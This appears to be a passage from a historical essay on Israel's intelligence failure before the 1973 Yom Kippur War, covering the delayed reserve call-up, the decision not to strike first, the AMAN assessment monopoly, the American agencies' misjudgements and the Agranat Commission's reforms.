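Zeira still had doubts and said that Sadat had not yet given the order and might back down. According to the Agranat Commission, Zeira had concluded early that morning that war would break out the same day, so either he had second thoughts or the commission simplified his position. His doubts made little difference by then, because the others had a warning they trusted more than his estimate.

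Meir sided with Elazar on the reserves, saying that Israel had to be in the best possible position if war broke out. Sources disagree about how many reservists she agreed to call up. Rabinovich describes a compromise of 100,000 to 120,000. In Ynet's version, Dayan finally told Elazar to call up the whole reserve force, and the Agranat Commission praised Meir for ordering full mobilisation. These may be successive stages of one decision, since the minutes show her starting with a gradual call-up and moving towards a broader one.

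The discussion ended at about 09:25. Elazar had sent his aide out shortly after nine to start calling up two divisions. Rabinovich estimates that the disagreement had delayed the call-up by almost three hours, a delay that AMAN did not cause. If the ministers had ordered the same call-up at their meeting on Friday, the reservists would have had about 26 hours before the attack instead of less than five.

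At 11:00, Dayan was still thinking about the consequences of a false alarm. Joffre quotes him asking Elazar when the army would send the reservists home if the Arabs did not open fire. Elazar answered that he would release them if the attack was cancelled, but not if it was only put off for a day or two.

When the full cabinet met at noon, several ministers were hearing of the crisis for the first time, according to Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out*, and there was little left for them to decide. Dayan reviewed the reports that war would begin at 18:00. Meir had just told the ministers that the hour was uncertain and that war might begin at 16:00. Then a siren sounded, and when her military secretary came in to say that the Syrians had opened fire, she said, "So they did surprise us, after all."

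### Why Israel did not strike first

Elazar also asked to attack before the Arabs did. He proposed bombing the Syrian airfields at noon and the anti-aircraft missiles at 15:00, then sending the air force against the Syrian ground troops at 17:00. He said this would save many lives. Dayan rejected striking "even five minutes beforehand", and Meir, although tempted, effectively refused.

Meir refused to strike first because Israel would need American weapons and diplomatic support if there was a war, and Henry Kissinger had advised two successive Israeli ambassadors never to let Israel appear to have started one. "If we strike first we won't get help from anybody," she said. Tsoref adds in *Golda Meir's Leadership in the Yom Kippur War* that she had faced this problem before, as the foreign minister who led the diplomatic struggle after Israel's 1956 Sinai campaign, which ended in a reluctant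 withdrawal. She and Dayan also thought that the world had tolerated a first strike in 1967 because Israel was then small and exposed, and would not tolerate another now that its borders lay far from its towns.

Later that morning she promised the American ambassador, Kenneth Keating, that Israel would not strike first. Kissinger passed this on to the Soviets and the Egyptians, and warned the Israeli embassy that Israel was now committed.

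AMAN's estimate can't explain this decision, because by then Meir believed that war was coming. A confident warning from Zeira two days earlier would have left her just as dependent on American weapons, and with the reserves in place she would have had less reason to take the risk. The strike might not have happened even if she had approved it, since Rabinovich notes that cloud over Syria would have ruled it out.

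The earlier reassurances probably affected the decision indirectly, by making a first strike harder to justify, but they were not the reason Meir turned it down. Israel had assured the Americans only the day before that there was no danger, and Keating and his deputy were stunned to hear that an attack was now expected. Elazar himself suggested that Israel might be able to strike if the Americans confirmed by noon that an attack was certain, but they were unlikely to confirm on a few hours' notice something that Israel had been denying all week.

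Meir briefly regretted her choice. On the afternoon of 7 October, with the Syrians deep in the Golan, she said that if Israel were ever in such a situation again, it should ignore the world and let the army strike first. Tsoref describes this as her only expression of remorse on the subject during the war.

Harkabi writes in *Interlude Complacent Alert* that the military proposed calling up the reserves too late, partly because it believed the Arabs were only holding an exercise and partly because it feared that a full call-up would lead to escalation. Only the belief in an exercise came from AMAN. The fear of escalation was closely related to Dayan's objections to both a large call-up and a first strike, which makes the two decisions easy to confuse. AMAN's estimate therefore accounts for much of the delay in mobilising, but Dayan's diplomatic worries would still have been an obstacle had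 the estimate been different.

### How likely must a war be before a country mobilises?

Elazar told his generals that war was less likely than no war. That is a good reason not to predict a war, but it has little bearing on whether to prepare for one, since people also prepare for dangers they do not expect, as when they insure their houses against fire.

The action threshold is the probability above which a precaution is worth its cost. Let *C* be the cost of mobilising, *L* the loss that mobilising would avert if war came, and *p* the probability of war. A government that mobilises bears *C* whether or not war comes, while one that waits loses *p* × *L* on average. A government should therefore mobilise when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C* ÷ *L*.

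If a call-up would avert a loss fifty times its cost, mobilising is worthwhile when the probability of war exceeds 1 ÷ 50, or 2%. Suppose "low probability" meant 5%. Over a hundred such alarms, a government that always mobilised would spend 100 units and avert five losses of 50 units each, or 250 in all. The policy would be right even though 95 of the call-ups turned out to be unnecessary.

The ratio is only an illustration, and it is debatable. *L* includes only the losses that the reserves would have prevented, so it is smaller than the total losses from the war. *C* includes more than wages and lost work, because repeated false alarms tire people out and a call-up could itself frighten the other side into attacking. If *C* were a tenth of *L*, the threshold would be 10%, and a 5% chance of war would not justify a call-up. Nobody could therefore judge whether a "low" probability was low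 enough without comparing *C* with *L*, and no one in the minutes does so.

Putting the regular army on alert disrupted the country far less than calling up the reserves, which would have emptied workplaces, so an alert made sense at a much lower probability of war. This is roughly how Elazar could agree with Zeira on 5 October and still order the alert.

If the government could rely on AMAN's promise to warn it in time, it could wait for that warning before mobilising. The decision then depended on the chance of a war that came without timely warning. The table shows this for the 2% threshold, using 5% and 32%, the higher figure from the earlier example of the two build-ups.

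| Chance of war | Chance that AMAN warns in time | Chance of war without timely warning | Mobilise now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 5% | Yes |
| 5% | 90% | 0.5% | No |
| 32% | 90% | 3.2% | Yes |
| 32% | 95% | 1.6% | No |

A minister who was 95% sure that AMAN would give the warning it promised could thus put the chance of war at nearly one in three and still reasonably wait. This fits what happened on 5 October, when the leaders' doubts grew but they did not change their decision on the reserves. It also suggests that Zeira's promise did more harm than his estimate of the chance of war. Many people questioned the estimate, but Elazar was still telling his generals on the last day before the war that they would be warned.

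### What "low probability" concealed

Zeira and Shalev used much the same words in December, April and October, although the evidence had changed a great deal. A listener could not tell whether "low" meant 1% or 20%, which are on opposite sides of a 2% threshold, or whether the probability had risen since the last meeting. On 5 October Zeira admitted he had more question marks than the day before, yet he lowered his rating from "low" to "lower than low". If he had used numbers, he would have found it harder to report growing doubt and a falling probability at the same meeting.

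By calling the risk "low", Zeira was also in effect making a recommendation, since most people think they need not act on a low risk. Nobody had asked him to judge whether the risk justified acting. Marwan, by contrast, gave Zamir a figure of 99 per cent and explained what could still prove his warning wrong, Gross reports.

Numerical probabilities would not have been enough, however. *An Experiment in Decision Analysis in Israel in 1975* (Lanir and Kahneman, 2006) describes how Zvi Lanir, who worked in the Foreign Ministry, and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who studied judgement, tried presenting them to the government. Trained interviewers asked 19 people, including intelligence analysts and academics, how probable various events were if the current talks with Egypt succeeded or failed. The report's main finding was that failure would make war more likely. The ministry's director-general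 responded to the estimated increase in the chance of war with Syria by saying, "10 percent increase? That is a small difference."

If the threshold for a call-up is 2%, an increase of ten percentage points is five times that threshold. The director-general had nothing to compare the increase with. Yigal Allon, the foreign minister, who had been in the room on the morning of 6 October 1973, was also largely indifferent to the figures. He found the report useful because a few of its judgements surprised him and made him think harder. On 3 October, Meir perhaps most lacked someone who could surprise her in that way.

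### Who should have set the threshold?

An intelligence officer can estimate *p* but has no special knowledge of *C* or *L*. The burden of a call-up (*C*) fell on the treasury, employers, families at Yom Kippur and Israel's relations with Washington, while the losses from a surprise attack (*L*) fell mainly on the soldiers at the front. Weighing the two is a political choice, so the cabinet should have made it, with the chief of staff advising on what the reserves could achieve.

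Authority over security was divided so vaguely that nobody was clearly responsible for deciding when to take more precautions. The Agranat Commission nevertheless held that Dayan had not been obliged to order more than Elazar and Zeira advised. That reasoning effectively left the decision to Elazar, who was relying on Zeira's promise. According to The Jerusalem Post, the commission also blamed Zeira personally for not initiating the reserve call-up, although that decision was not the intelligence chief's to make.

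According to Even, political and military leaders should manage military and diplomatic risks together. In 1973 Elazar mostly argued about the military danger and Dayan about the diplomatic one. They combined the two only on the morning the war began, in front of a prime minister who, by her own admission, did not know what a division was. They could have done so in the summer, because after the May alert the government knew roughly what a call-up cost and had months to decide how much risk it would accept before ordering another.

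## How much of the failure does the monopoly explain?

Several things went wrong in 1973, and writers who disagree about the cause are often explaining different failures. AMAN misjudged Sadat. Some of the evidence and most of the doubts never reached the decision-makers. They held off calling up the reserves even after they had begun to worry, and the regular army then proved weaker than they had assumed. The monopoly could be the main cause of one of these failures and have little to do with another.

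### The case against a single assessor

The historian Avi Shlaim argued in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates* that the monopoly was "largely responsible" for the narrow and dogmatic thinking in the estimates ministers received, because AMAN's analysts never had to defend their views against an independent evaluation. He pointed out that neither the major Western powers nor even the leading communist ones left evaluation to one agency.

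Shlaim's argument draws on a distinction by Klaus Knorr, an American scholar of strategy. In a "technical surprise", the opponent hides a capability or a plan but acts consistently with what analysts expect of him. In a "behavioural surprise", he does something their expectations had ruled out. Shlaim classes October 1973 as a behavioural surprise, caused by expectations that had once been realistic but were out of date. This fits his case against the monopoly, because AMAN could already see the armies and needed somebody with different expectations to look at the same facts more than it needed additional facts.

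But false theories have also taken hold in countries with several intelligence agencies. A Senate report on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 blamed the American surprise mainly on the agencies' conviction that putting strategic missiles in Cuba was incompatible with Soviet policy. In 1950 North Korea's invasion of the South surprised President Truman's officials, who had assumed that the Soviet Union would not risk a general war for several years. Shlaim himself cites both cases, and claims only that better institutions would make such failures less frequent.

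Shlaim also thought that Israel's political leaders dominated intelligence too much, a criticism people quote less often. In his view, Dayan had blurred the line between minister and officer by regularly having generals brief the cabinet. When an organisation adopts a policy and favours reports that support it, the staff it sends to gather facts can end up supplying more reports of that kind. If Shlaim was right, a second agency might have drifted towards the same conclusions as AMAN, since it would have served the same ministers.

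### Signals and noise

Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor offers an explanation that doesn't require anyone to be dogmatic. INSS (2025), the national security institute in Tel Aviv, summarises her as arguing that the Americans had no concrete warning and failed to distinguish signals of an attack from the noise of irrelevant and misleading information.

Analysts faced many misleading signals in 1973. Sadat had threatened war so often over the previous two years that they could reasonably treat his threats as a bargaining tactic, according to the CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013), a collection of declassified documents and historical essays. Egypt and Syria deliberately added to the misleading signals. For example, they planted a report in a Lebanese newspaper about neglected Soviet equipment along the canal and welcomed Kissinger's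 peace initiatives in September. Shlaim accused the Agranat Commission of dwelling on signals that look obvious only in hindsight and giving too little attention to the many signs that had pointed the other way.

But INSS reports that later studies of surprise attacks, including the German invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941, the Chinese attack in Korea and the Yom Kippur War, found that the victims had reliable warnings but misinterpreted them. Noise is a good explanation of why the Egyptian exercise looked harmless in late September, but a poor one of the failure on 5 October, when Zeira called the Soviet departures the most serious sign and admitted that he could not explain them.

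Richard Betts, an American political scientist, was more pessimistic than Wohlstetter and argued that no reform can abolish intelligence failures. In his view, competing analyses may only show a leader how ambiguous the evidence is, and the leader can then pick the one he likes. Shlaim agrees that nobody can eliminate surprise. They disagree about how much a second assessor would help, and a single war can't show how often it would. The records of 1973 allow a narrower test, because they show what other possible assessors believed at the time.

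### Zeira's and Bendman's minds

Some scholars think the people at AMAN mattered more than its monopoly. Bar-Joseph and Kruglanski (2003), in *Intelligence Failure and Need for Cognitive Closure*, trace much of the surprise to Zeira and to Bendman, the head of his Egyptian desk. The need for closure, which the psychologist Arie Kruglanski is known for studying, is the desire for any definite answer rather than continued uncertainty. People in whom this need is strong tend to seize on an early answer and then take in little that might contradict it. In experiments, time pressure has the same effect and also makes people less patient with anyone who disagrees.

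The study uses a historical method, applying this concept from experimental psychology to newly available evidence about the circumstances of the attack. Much of what we know about Zeira fits the concept. For example, he professed certainty in the first days of October while his own head of collection was pressing him to use every source.

Explaining the failure by Zeira's need for closure can easily become circular. If the main evidence for that need is that he refused to change his mind in October 1973, citing it adds little to the fact that he refused. It would help to know how he behaved on other questions, and how many officers with the same temperament judged the Egyptians correctly. Zeira had also inherited the Concept, most of AMAN's analysts accepted it, and the CIA's analysts, who had never worked for him, thought war unlikely too. His temperament therefore can't be the main reason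 people believed there would be no war. It may well be a reason AMAN's written estimate stayed the same on 5 October, when even he had more questions than answers.

Bar-Joseph has also accused Zeira of misconduct, chiefly for letting Elazar and Dayan believe that the special listening devices were on, though the devices might have picked up nothing even if Zeira had switched them on. Bar-Joseph generalizes his argument in a later book on surprise attacks. According to INSS's *Sudden attack* (2022), a review of that book, he attributes most of the surprises in it to one or two people, usually a leader and an intelligence figure, who clung to a preconception after it was no longer relevant. In his view, warning failures often begin with conscious acts by the heads of intelligence. The reviewer objects that this reduces the story to some people who were right all along, such as Zamir, and others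 who misled everybody, such as Zeira and Bendman.

These personal explanations fit quite well with Shlaim's, although the two kinds are usually set against each other. Zeira's temperament affected the only estimate that ministers had, whereas in a country with three assessors, the other two would outvote or at least contradict a stubborn director. The monopoly therefore made his character matter more. Scholars who favour personal explanations nonetheless tend to distrust reorganisation. ISSF's *Roundtable 10-15* discusses a book by Bar-Joseph and Rose McDermott that adds narcissism to the need for closure, and all the reviewers join the two in criticising the American belief that organisational reform will end intelligence failures.

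A second estimate would not have exposed the truth about the devices, though. Somebody outside AMAN would have needed the right to inspect how it collected its material.

### Was it groupthink?

Groupthink is the psychologist Irving Janis's term for members of a close-knit group suppressing their doubts to preserve agreement. The CIA's internal post-mortem listed it as one cause of the American failure in 1973, along with preconceptions about Arab armies, too much information, and the assumption that Arab leaders would reason as the analysts did. There are signs of it in Israel too, such as the meeting under Shalev at which nobody raised a hand to disagree.

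Oren doubts that groupthink explains AMAN's error. He argues that every government has to plan on some working assumptions, and that the Concept came from Egyptian discussions and documents that Marwan had supplied, not from an Israeli group persuading itself. He adds that the intelligence services argued at length about the Scud missiles, which a group suppressing doubt would not do.

Oren is right about where the Concept came from, but the dispute over the Scuds is weaker evidence than he suggests, because the analysts were arguing about whether Egypt had the weapon it was waiting for. Hardly anyone in the research department questioned whether Egypt was still waiting. Oren himself says that the analysts did not fully account for the possibility that Sadat, if desperate enough, would go to war before his arsenal was ready.

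A second group of assessors outside AMAN would be a fairly good remedy for groupthink, since they would have no AMAN colleagues to please. It would help only if they did not start out with the same beliefs as AMAN.

### The leaders' own responsibility

Oren's main argument is that Israel's leaders have used AMAN as an excuse. He writes that about 36 hours before the attack, Dayan and Elazar stopped relying on AMAN's "low probability" estimate and took the possibility of war as their working assumption. Meir and several ministers did the same later that day. They asked the Americans to calm the Arabs and the Soviets, and did not call up the reserves. If they had already set the estimate aside, it can't have stopped them from mobilising.

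In Oren's account, the leaders waited because they thought the risk was acceptable. They believed that the regular army would stop any attack, a belief he calls the real Concept, and that Israel would then counter-attack and gain new ground. The war soon disproved this. According to Oren, less than a week after it began, the air force had lost so many aircraft and pilots that its commander pleaded for an immediate ceasefire. The leaders also thought, Oren writes, that acting on the signs of war would have worse consequences than doing nothing, "especially three weeks before an election". He argues that if they had taken a gloomier view of the balance of forces, they would not have needed the Mossad or the Foreign Ministry to raise AMAN's estimate of the probability of war from "low" to "medium" or "high".

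His criticism extends to diplomacy. When Meir met Nixon and Kissinger on 1 March 1973, she would move Israeli troops back only a few dozen kilometres from the canal, whereas Sadat wanted a guarantee of an eventual full withdrawal. If that deadlock led to war, breaking it would have been better for Israel than a better forecast of the war.

The large call-up that followed Marwan's last message counts against part of this argument. Only the probability of war had changed since the previous day. The election was just as close, and the leaders had received no bad news about the regular army. If they had thought the worst case bearable, or had been determined not to mobilise before an election, a higher probability should not have led them to mobilise so quickly. The electoral motive is also hard to document, because politicians seldom record such motives. Dayan's recorded objections were about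 how other countries would see a call-up.

The leaders' confidence in the regulars was partly tied to AMAN too, because the army had no detailed plan for a defence without reserves, and it had none because AMAN had promised a warning. Still, Oren identifies a gap that a second intelligence estimate would not have filled. AMAN, the Mossad and the Foreign Ministry all studied foreigners, but somebody also had to judge how long Israel's own garrisons could hold out alone.

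### Would the Mossad or the Foreign Ministry have judged differently?

The Mossad had a better starting point than AMAN, because Marwan, who had reported Sadat's change of mind, was its agent. A research department inside the Mossad would have been reading reports from the agency's own best source, and would have been less committed to a theory that he had since abandoned.

The Mossad's conduct suggests that giving it an analysis department might not have prevented the failure. In December 1972 Zamir was more doubtful than Zeira, but he too expected only local incidents. The Mossad did not challenge AMAN's estimate over the summer despite Marwan's report about the missiles, and when Marwan's alert arrived on the night of 4 October, Zamir flew to London without telling Meir. Zamir might have been bolder with analysts behind him, but a new department would probably have recruited some of them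 from AMAN, and they would have brought their assumptions with them.

A Foreign Ministry estimate would have been useful for a different reason. The open question in 1973 was political, because Egypt was plainly too weak to win outright and analysts had to judge whether Sadat would fight anyway. But according to Shalom, in *US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger on the Yom Kippur War*, Kissinger said that the foreign minister, Abba Eban, saw no reason for new peace talks when they met a few days before the attack, because he considered the military position "absolutely stable". Kissinger said this to his staff after the war had begun, and he had reason to remember the meeting that way. If his account is accurate, Eban may have been repeating what AMAN had told him, as ministers had no other source. Independent analysts in his own ministry might have told him something else, but they would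 also have needed to know about Meir's secret contacts with Sadat and Kissinger, which she had kept even from Zeira.

The State Department had a unit of this kind, the Bureau of Intelligence and Research. In a May 1973 memorandum, since published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, the bureau correctly warned of a "better than even bet" that Egypt and Israel would be at war "by autumn". It reasoned that Sadat would attack without specific military objectives, to make the great powers intervene so that he could recover the Sinai. That was close to his real plan, and the bureau reached it by asking what he could gain politically. The memorandum shows that analysts could have escaped the Concept with the information available at the time, though the bureau's later record makes clear that they might not have stayed free of it.

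### The American agencies as a test

The American agencies mostly did no better than Israeli military intelligence, even though the United States had no assessment monopoly. This is evidence against the monopoly as the cause of the failure.

| Date in 1973 | Who | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May | The agencies jointly | Substantial fighting "unlikely in the next few weeks" |
| May | State Department bureau | Better than even chance of war by autumn |
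| September | National Security Agency analysts | War is coming |
| 30 September | State Department bureau | Chances of an attack "dubious" |
| 30 September | CIA | Troop movements "very ominous", but Sadat is relying on political pressure |
| 5 October | CIA | Egypt does not appear to be preparing an offensive |
| 6 October | CIA | Neither side appears bent on starting a war |

The Defense Intelligence Agency, which served the Pentagon, made much the same judgements as the CIA in the last week before the war. Even after news of the fighting arrived on 6 October, according to the CIA's history, its watch committee could find no hard evidence of a major coordinated offensive. It suggested that each side was reacting to threats it saw from the other.

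In the joint estimate of 17 May, the agencies correctly identified why Egypt might go to war but drew few conclusions from this. They wrote that if Egypt started a war, it would do so despite the military consequences, not in the hope of military gains. They also thought Sadat might be unable to resist using force to make Washington act. But they didn't believe Egypt could seize and hold any part of the Sinai against Israeli opposition, and the only consequences they foresaw for the United States were those of another heavy Arab defeat. No agency dissented. The estimate covered only the next few weeks, so it did not strictly contradict the State Department's forecast for the autumn.

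### How independent was the American opinion?

On the morning of the attack, according to an Israeli record quoted by Shalom, the American ambassador, Keating, reminded Meir of what Israel had been telling his embassy. He said Washington's first telegram about the troops on both borders had been close to panic, but the embassy's attaché then visited the Israeli army and "received a reassuring briefing". On 5 October the embassy passed on more questions from Washington. Israel answered that it knew of the unscheduled Soviet flights to Egypt and Syria but was unsure of their purpose. It described the Egyptian deployment as defensive and gave a similar answer about Syria. When the Americans asked whether Sukhoi bombers had returned to an airfield north of Damascus, the Israelis said they did not know whether the bombers had returned or what it would mean if they had.

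In two of these answers, the Israelis admitted that they had no explanation for the Soviet flights and had lost track of some bombers. The embassy could have reported this, but top officials in Washington received a calmer account. An American intelligence report from the day before the war, quoted by Ynetnews, relayed Israel's view that the Egyptian manoeuvres were normal and the Syrian ones defensive.

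Kissinger had been worried since the end of September. On Sunday 30 September, Simcha Dinitz, the Israeli ambassador in Washington, assured him that there was no possibility of an attack. Kissinger was still uneasy, so he asked the CIA and the State Department's intelligence bureau for their own estimates. Both agreed with Dinitz that an attack was highly improbable, but according to the CIA's history, the American agencies relied heavily on Israel for both data and judgements. They assumed that Israel would notice any major attack on itself and ask for help, and their analysts found it difficult to contradict a country about its own security. Charles Allen, a former CIA analyst, told New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) that Israel's vigorous replies to American questions had a tremendous effect on the agency's assessments.

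A second assessor adds little protection if it usually adopts the first one's view. Suppose each of two assessors, working alone, would miss 30% of coming wars. If their errors are independent, both miss the same war 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. If the second instead adopts the first one's view in 80% of cases and judges independently in the rest, both miss 0.3 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3), or about 26%, of wars, compared with 30% for a single assessor.

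Israel also relied on American assessments. Vanetik and Shalom, two Israeli historians, argue that the American misjudgement strengthened AMAN's belief in the Concept. Each government could take reassurance from the other's agreement, although much of that agreement was based on its own opinion.

Ray Cline, who headed the State Department's bureau, said during the war that "we were brainwashed by the Israelis, who brainwashed themselves". This would explain why his bureau rated the chance of war better than even in May but "dubious" in September, though he was also excusing himself. Some American errors did not come from Israel. On 30 September, the CIA doubted an attack mainly because Sadat had spent months building up political and economic pressure on Israel, not because Egypt lacked aircraft, as Israeli analysts argued. The agency was also reorganising how it wrote estimates, and some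 of its most knowledgeable Middle East analysts had just moved to other jobs.

Washington had earlier read Israeli assessments more critically. On 5 May James Schlesinger, then director of the CIA, wrote that the Israelis "probably are more concerned than their intelligence assessments indicate" (Schlesinger (1973), in *Assessment of Indications of Hostilities Between the Arab States and Israel*). Kissinger later suspected that Israel played down Arab threats so that the United States could not use the danger of war to press it for concessions. If he was even partly right, the assessments that American analysts treated as professional estimates were also diplomatic messages.

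### The analysts who did expect war

The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, had its own evidence and reached a different conclusion. Keeley (2023) argues that by September its analysts expected Egypt to attack. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *NSA Review Of Intelligence Failures In The Yom Kippur War*, an intern in the agency's Middle East office was the first to think war was imminent, and her colleagues gradually came to agree. The rules barred the agency from producing "finished intelligence" (analysis for policymakers), so the intern briefed the CIA on 4 October, but the CIA was sceptical.

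This comes from the agency's own review, written after the outcome was known, and some office in so large a system would probably have guessed right anyway. Even so, it is the best evidence in the American case for Shlaim's thesis. The analysts who dissented were those least dependent on Israel, but Washington did not benefit because they had no authority to write an estimate. In the United States, a few agencies that thought alike shared something like AMAN's monopoly on this question.

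CIA officers were also divided. Some in the branch that ran agents abroad were more worried than the analysts but could not persuade them to issue a stronger warning.

Kissinger had private warnings from Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, that the Arabs were serious, but did not share them with the CIA. William Colby, who had become the agency's director a month before the war, later told Kissinger that he could have done a better job if the White House had not cut him off from such material. Meir had also withheld such material from Zeira, and adding assessors does little good when the political leader withholds important evidence from them.

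### What would ministers have done with two opinions?

Israel's leaders had already acted on conflicting advice once, when they approved Elazar's partial call-up in the spring despite Zeira's estimate. But Elazar was the chief of staff and was asking for a specific measure, unlike the ministers who had doubted Zeira's logic in December.

A paper from the Mossad or the Foreign Ministry would have carried less weight than Elazar did. But Meir's questions on 3 October showed that she was looking for grounds to doubt military intelligence's assessment. If another professional had told her at that meeting that Egypt no longer needed the aircraft, she probably would not have ended it by thanking Shalev for calming her, and she would have had good reason to bring the matter to the cabinet the next day. A partial call-up like the one in May would then have been quite plausible, though a full one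 would not, given Dayan's fear of appearing to start a war and the false alarm that spring.

The effect of a second opinion would have depended on whether it disputed AMAN's estimate of the chance of war or its promise of timely warning. In the earlier illustration, a call-up is worthwhile once the chance of war without timely warning exceeds 2%. Suppose AMAN puts the chance of war at 5%, a second assessor puts it at 30%, and ministers take the average, 17.5%. If they are 90% sure that AMAN will warn them in time, the chance of war without timely warning is only 1.75%, and they can still justify waiting. Now suppose the second assessor accepts AMAN's 5% but persuades ministers that the chance of timely warning is only 50%. The chance of war without timely warning is then 2.5%, and they should mobilise.

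So a sceptical look at Zeira's promise of a warning might have reversed the decision, even if a rival estimate of Sadat's intentions had not. The promise was also easier to check than Sadat's intentions. An outsider could see that the Egyptian army was already at the canal and that AMAN had never yet given such a warning in earnest.

### What a second assessor could have changed

The monopoly convincingly explains why ministers heard one opinion, but only partly explains why that opinion was wrong for so long. The premise that Egypt would wait for better weapons became outdated in the autumn of 1972, and a second body would have had almost a year to notice. Some analysts outside AMAN, at the State Department's intelligence bureau and the National Security Agency, did reason differently. But Zamir, Eban and the CIA did not, and a second assessor that took its evidence and staff from AMAN would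 most likely have agreed with it.

A second assessor with its own right to raw reports could also have brought together the separate doubts of Keniezer, Luntz and Siman-Tov. It could have seen the intercept about the Soviet evacuation without waiting until the next morning for one man's decision.

A dissenting paper on Sadat could have done much less to change the decisions of 5 and 6 October. By Friday the leaders already suspected that war might come. They waited because they trusted the regular army and the promised warning, and because Dayan feared the diplomatic consequences of a call-up. A dissenting paper would not have removed those reasons, increased American support for a first strike, or enlarged the garrisons on the canal and the Golan.

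If a dissent had persuaded ministers on Wednesday 3 October, the reserves could have been in place, but by midday on Friday there was too little time for an orderly call-up.

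## What reforms followed, and why did they not prevent the surprise of October 2023?

The argument about blame began on the second night of the war. According to Israel State Archives' *Golda Meir's Government and the Agranat Report, April 1974*, a minister asked at the cabinet meeting of 7 October 1973 why the army had called up the reserves so late. Meir angrily asked whether he wanted her to appoint a commission of inquiry immediately. Israel established one six weeks later.

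### The Agranat Commission

Chief Justice Shimon Agranat led the commission. The other members were Justice Moshe Landau, State Comptroller Yitzhak Nebenzahl, and two former chiefs of staff, Haim Laskov and Yigael Yadin. Yadin had recommended a counterweight to AMAN in the 1963 report he co-wrote, and the failure he was now investigating seemed to support that recommendation.

The cabinet limited the inquiry to the intelligence from the days before the war, how soldiers and ministers interpreted it, and the army's readiness and conduct until it had contained the attack. This left out the later Israeli offensive and the failed diplomacy of the previous years. Some ministers suspected that Meir's party wanted a secret inquiry to keep the failures from coming out before the election on 31 December. In January 1974 a newspaper article accused Meir, Dayan and Galili of making policy among themselves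 and ignoring the rest of the cabinet. Galili proposed that the commission investigate this too, but it did not.

The commission held 140 sessions and heard 58 witnesses before it published a partial report on 1 April 1974. According to CIE, it had held 156 sessions and heard 90 witnesses by the end of its work, and another 188 soldiers had testified in writing. The public saw very little of the reports. The second, of July 1974, was 423 pages long, of which the commission released six, according to yom-kippur-1973.info. When the final report followed in early 1975, JTA's *Behind the Headlines Agranat Report Seen as Whitewash of the Political Establishment* complained that Israelis had been given only 42 pages out of more than 1,500.

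The partial report blamed the army. It called for removing Zeira and Shalev from intelligence work and Elazar from his post as chief of staff. Bendman, the head of the Egyptian desk, also lost his post, as did Shmuel Gonen, who had commanded the southern front. The commission said it would judge ministers only on their direct responsibility, and on that basis it found no fault with Dayan and praised Meir.

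Many Israelis and some cabinet ministers thought this unjust. Yitzhak Rabin, then labour minister and a former chief of staff, asked whether the government could return the report to the commission, because it had avoided the question of the government's responsibility. The justice minister said it could not. Elazar announced his resignation at the same meeting and protested that the commission "did not treat us according to the same criteria", meaning himself and Dayan.

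To justify treating Dayan differently from Elazar, the Agranat Commission wrote that nobody had ever decided that the defence minister was a "Super Chief of Staff" who must guide the real one on operational matters. That would excuse a minister who had merely followed professional advice, but Dayan spoke firmly against a call-up on 5 October and argued for a smaller one the next morning. Elazar's complaint therefore seems fair. The commission expected him to prepare for what the enemy could do even while the enemy's intentions were unclear, but did not expect the same of Dayan.

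Large demonstrations followed, and Meir resigned within ten days. The Knesset later passed a basic law on the army, which placed the chief of staff under the cabinet's authority and made him subordinate to the defence minister. The law clarified the chain of command but did not specify who should warn the cabinet of a coming war.

### What became of the structural recommendations

The dismissals got most of the attention, but the commission also said that relying on a single assessor had gravely affected how the government judged the evidence, and it recommended six changes.

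| Recommendation | What Israel did | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| An intelligence adviser to the prime minister, from outside the army | Created an office for one | Lapsed; in 2004 prime ministers still had no intelligence staff |
| A stronger Foreign Ministry research unit, in charge of political analysis | Set up a new department | Gained influence for a short time under Dayan, who became foreign minister in 1977 |
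| A research unit in the Mossad | Created one, and another in the Shin Bet | Survives |
| Rules for sharing raw intelligence | Allowed both services to send it directly to political leaders | Survives, though the volume of material later became a problem |
| Room for dissent within AMAN | Created a "devil's advocate" unit | Survives, but it shrank |
| A narrower, military remit for AMAN | Very little | AMAN still leads on the national estimate |

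Reforms that added a department to an existing service lasted, but those that would have taken work away from AMAN or given the prime minister more control over intelligence did not. Zamir, the wartime head of the Mossad, explained why in a 2011 book that Roll summarises. AMAN refused to give up its position, and Rabin, who had succeeded Meir as prime minister, did not insist. His two most powerful ministers, Shimon Peres and Yigal Allon, did not want him to gain wide authority over intelligence, and he did not think the matter important enough for a quarrel.

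Zamir's own service stood to gain from the changes, so he had an interest in complaining that they had stalled. But his account fits what happened after 1963, when Eshkol also carried out the proposals that were easiest for him. It also fits AMAN's behaviour in 2003, when a Knesset committee began to investigate the intelligence services. The army and AMAN asked the committee to wait until they had finished their own investigations, while the Mossad cooperated from the start.

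AMAN took on more than before. *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (Kuperwasser, 2007) describes changes that AMAN made from the late 1990s, when Kuperwasser was one of its senior officers. It organised its analysts into nine teams, each covering a "system" of connected actors instead of a single country, and asked them to study ideology, religion and public opinion as well as armies. It began to offer ministers policy recommendations, which it kept separate from the intelligence picture. It also built an electronic network that gave decision-makers raw material and analysis almost immediately. With such a network in 1973, the prime minister would not have had to wait until morning for the intercept about the Soviet families.

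Under the same reform, the head of each team took charge of collection as well as analysis. Kuperwasser saw this as a way to stop information getting lost between departments. Closer contact between collectors and analysts might well have helped in 1973, since Digli's collectors wanted to switch on the listening devices. But an officer who controls both collection and analysis can also direct collection away from a danger he does not believe in, which leaves him with little evidence that he is wrong.

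Bar (2024), a former Israeli intelligence officer, recalls in the essay *7 October* that after the 1973 war the services also changed their method, giving more weight to what an enemy could do. They drew up a list of war indicators, visible preparations that analysts would tick off one by one. The more of these an enemy completed, the higher the probability of war, whether or not war seemed to make sense for him. This was a direct answer to the Concept, which had let analysts dismiss bridges and ammunition because they thought Sadat had no good reason to use them. Bar says that by 2023 the services followed the method mostly in name.

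Punishing the people who had been wrong also had a drawback. Oren describes how Shlomo Gazit, Zeira's successor, responded to signs in 1974 that Syria might attack again by presenting Dayan with 18 options, to avoid being accused of optimism. The list left Dayan hardly better informed than before.

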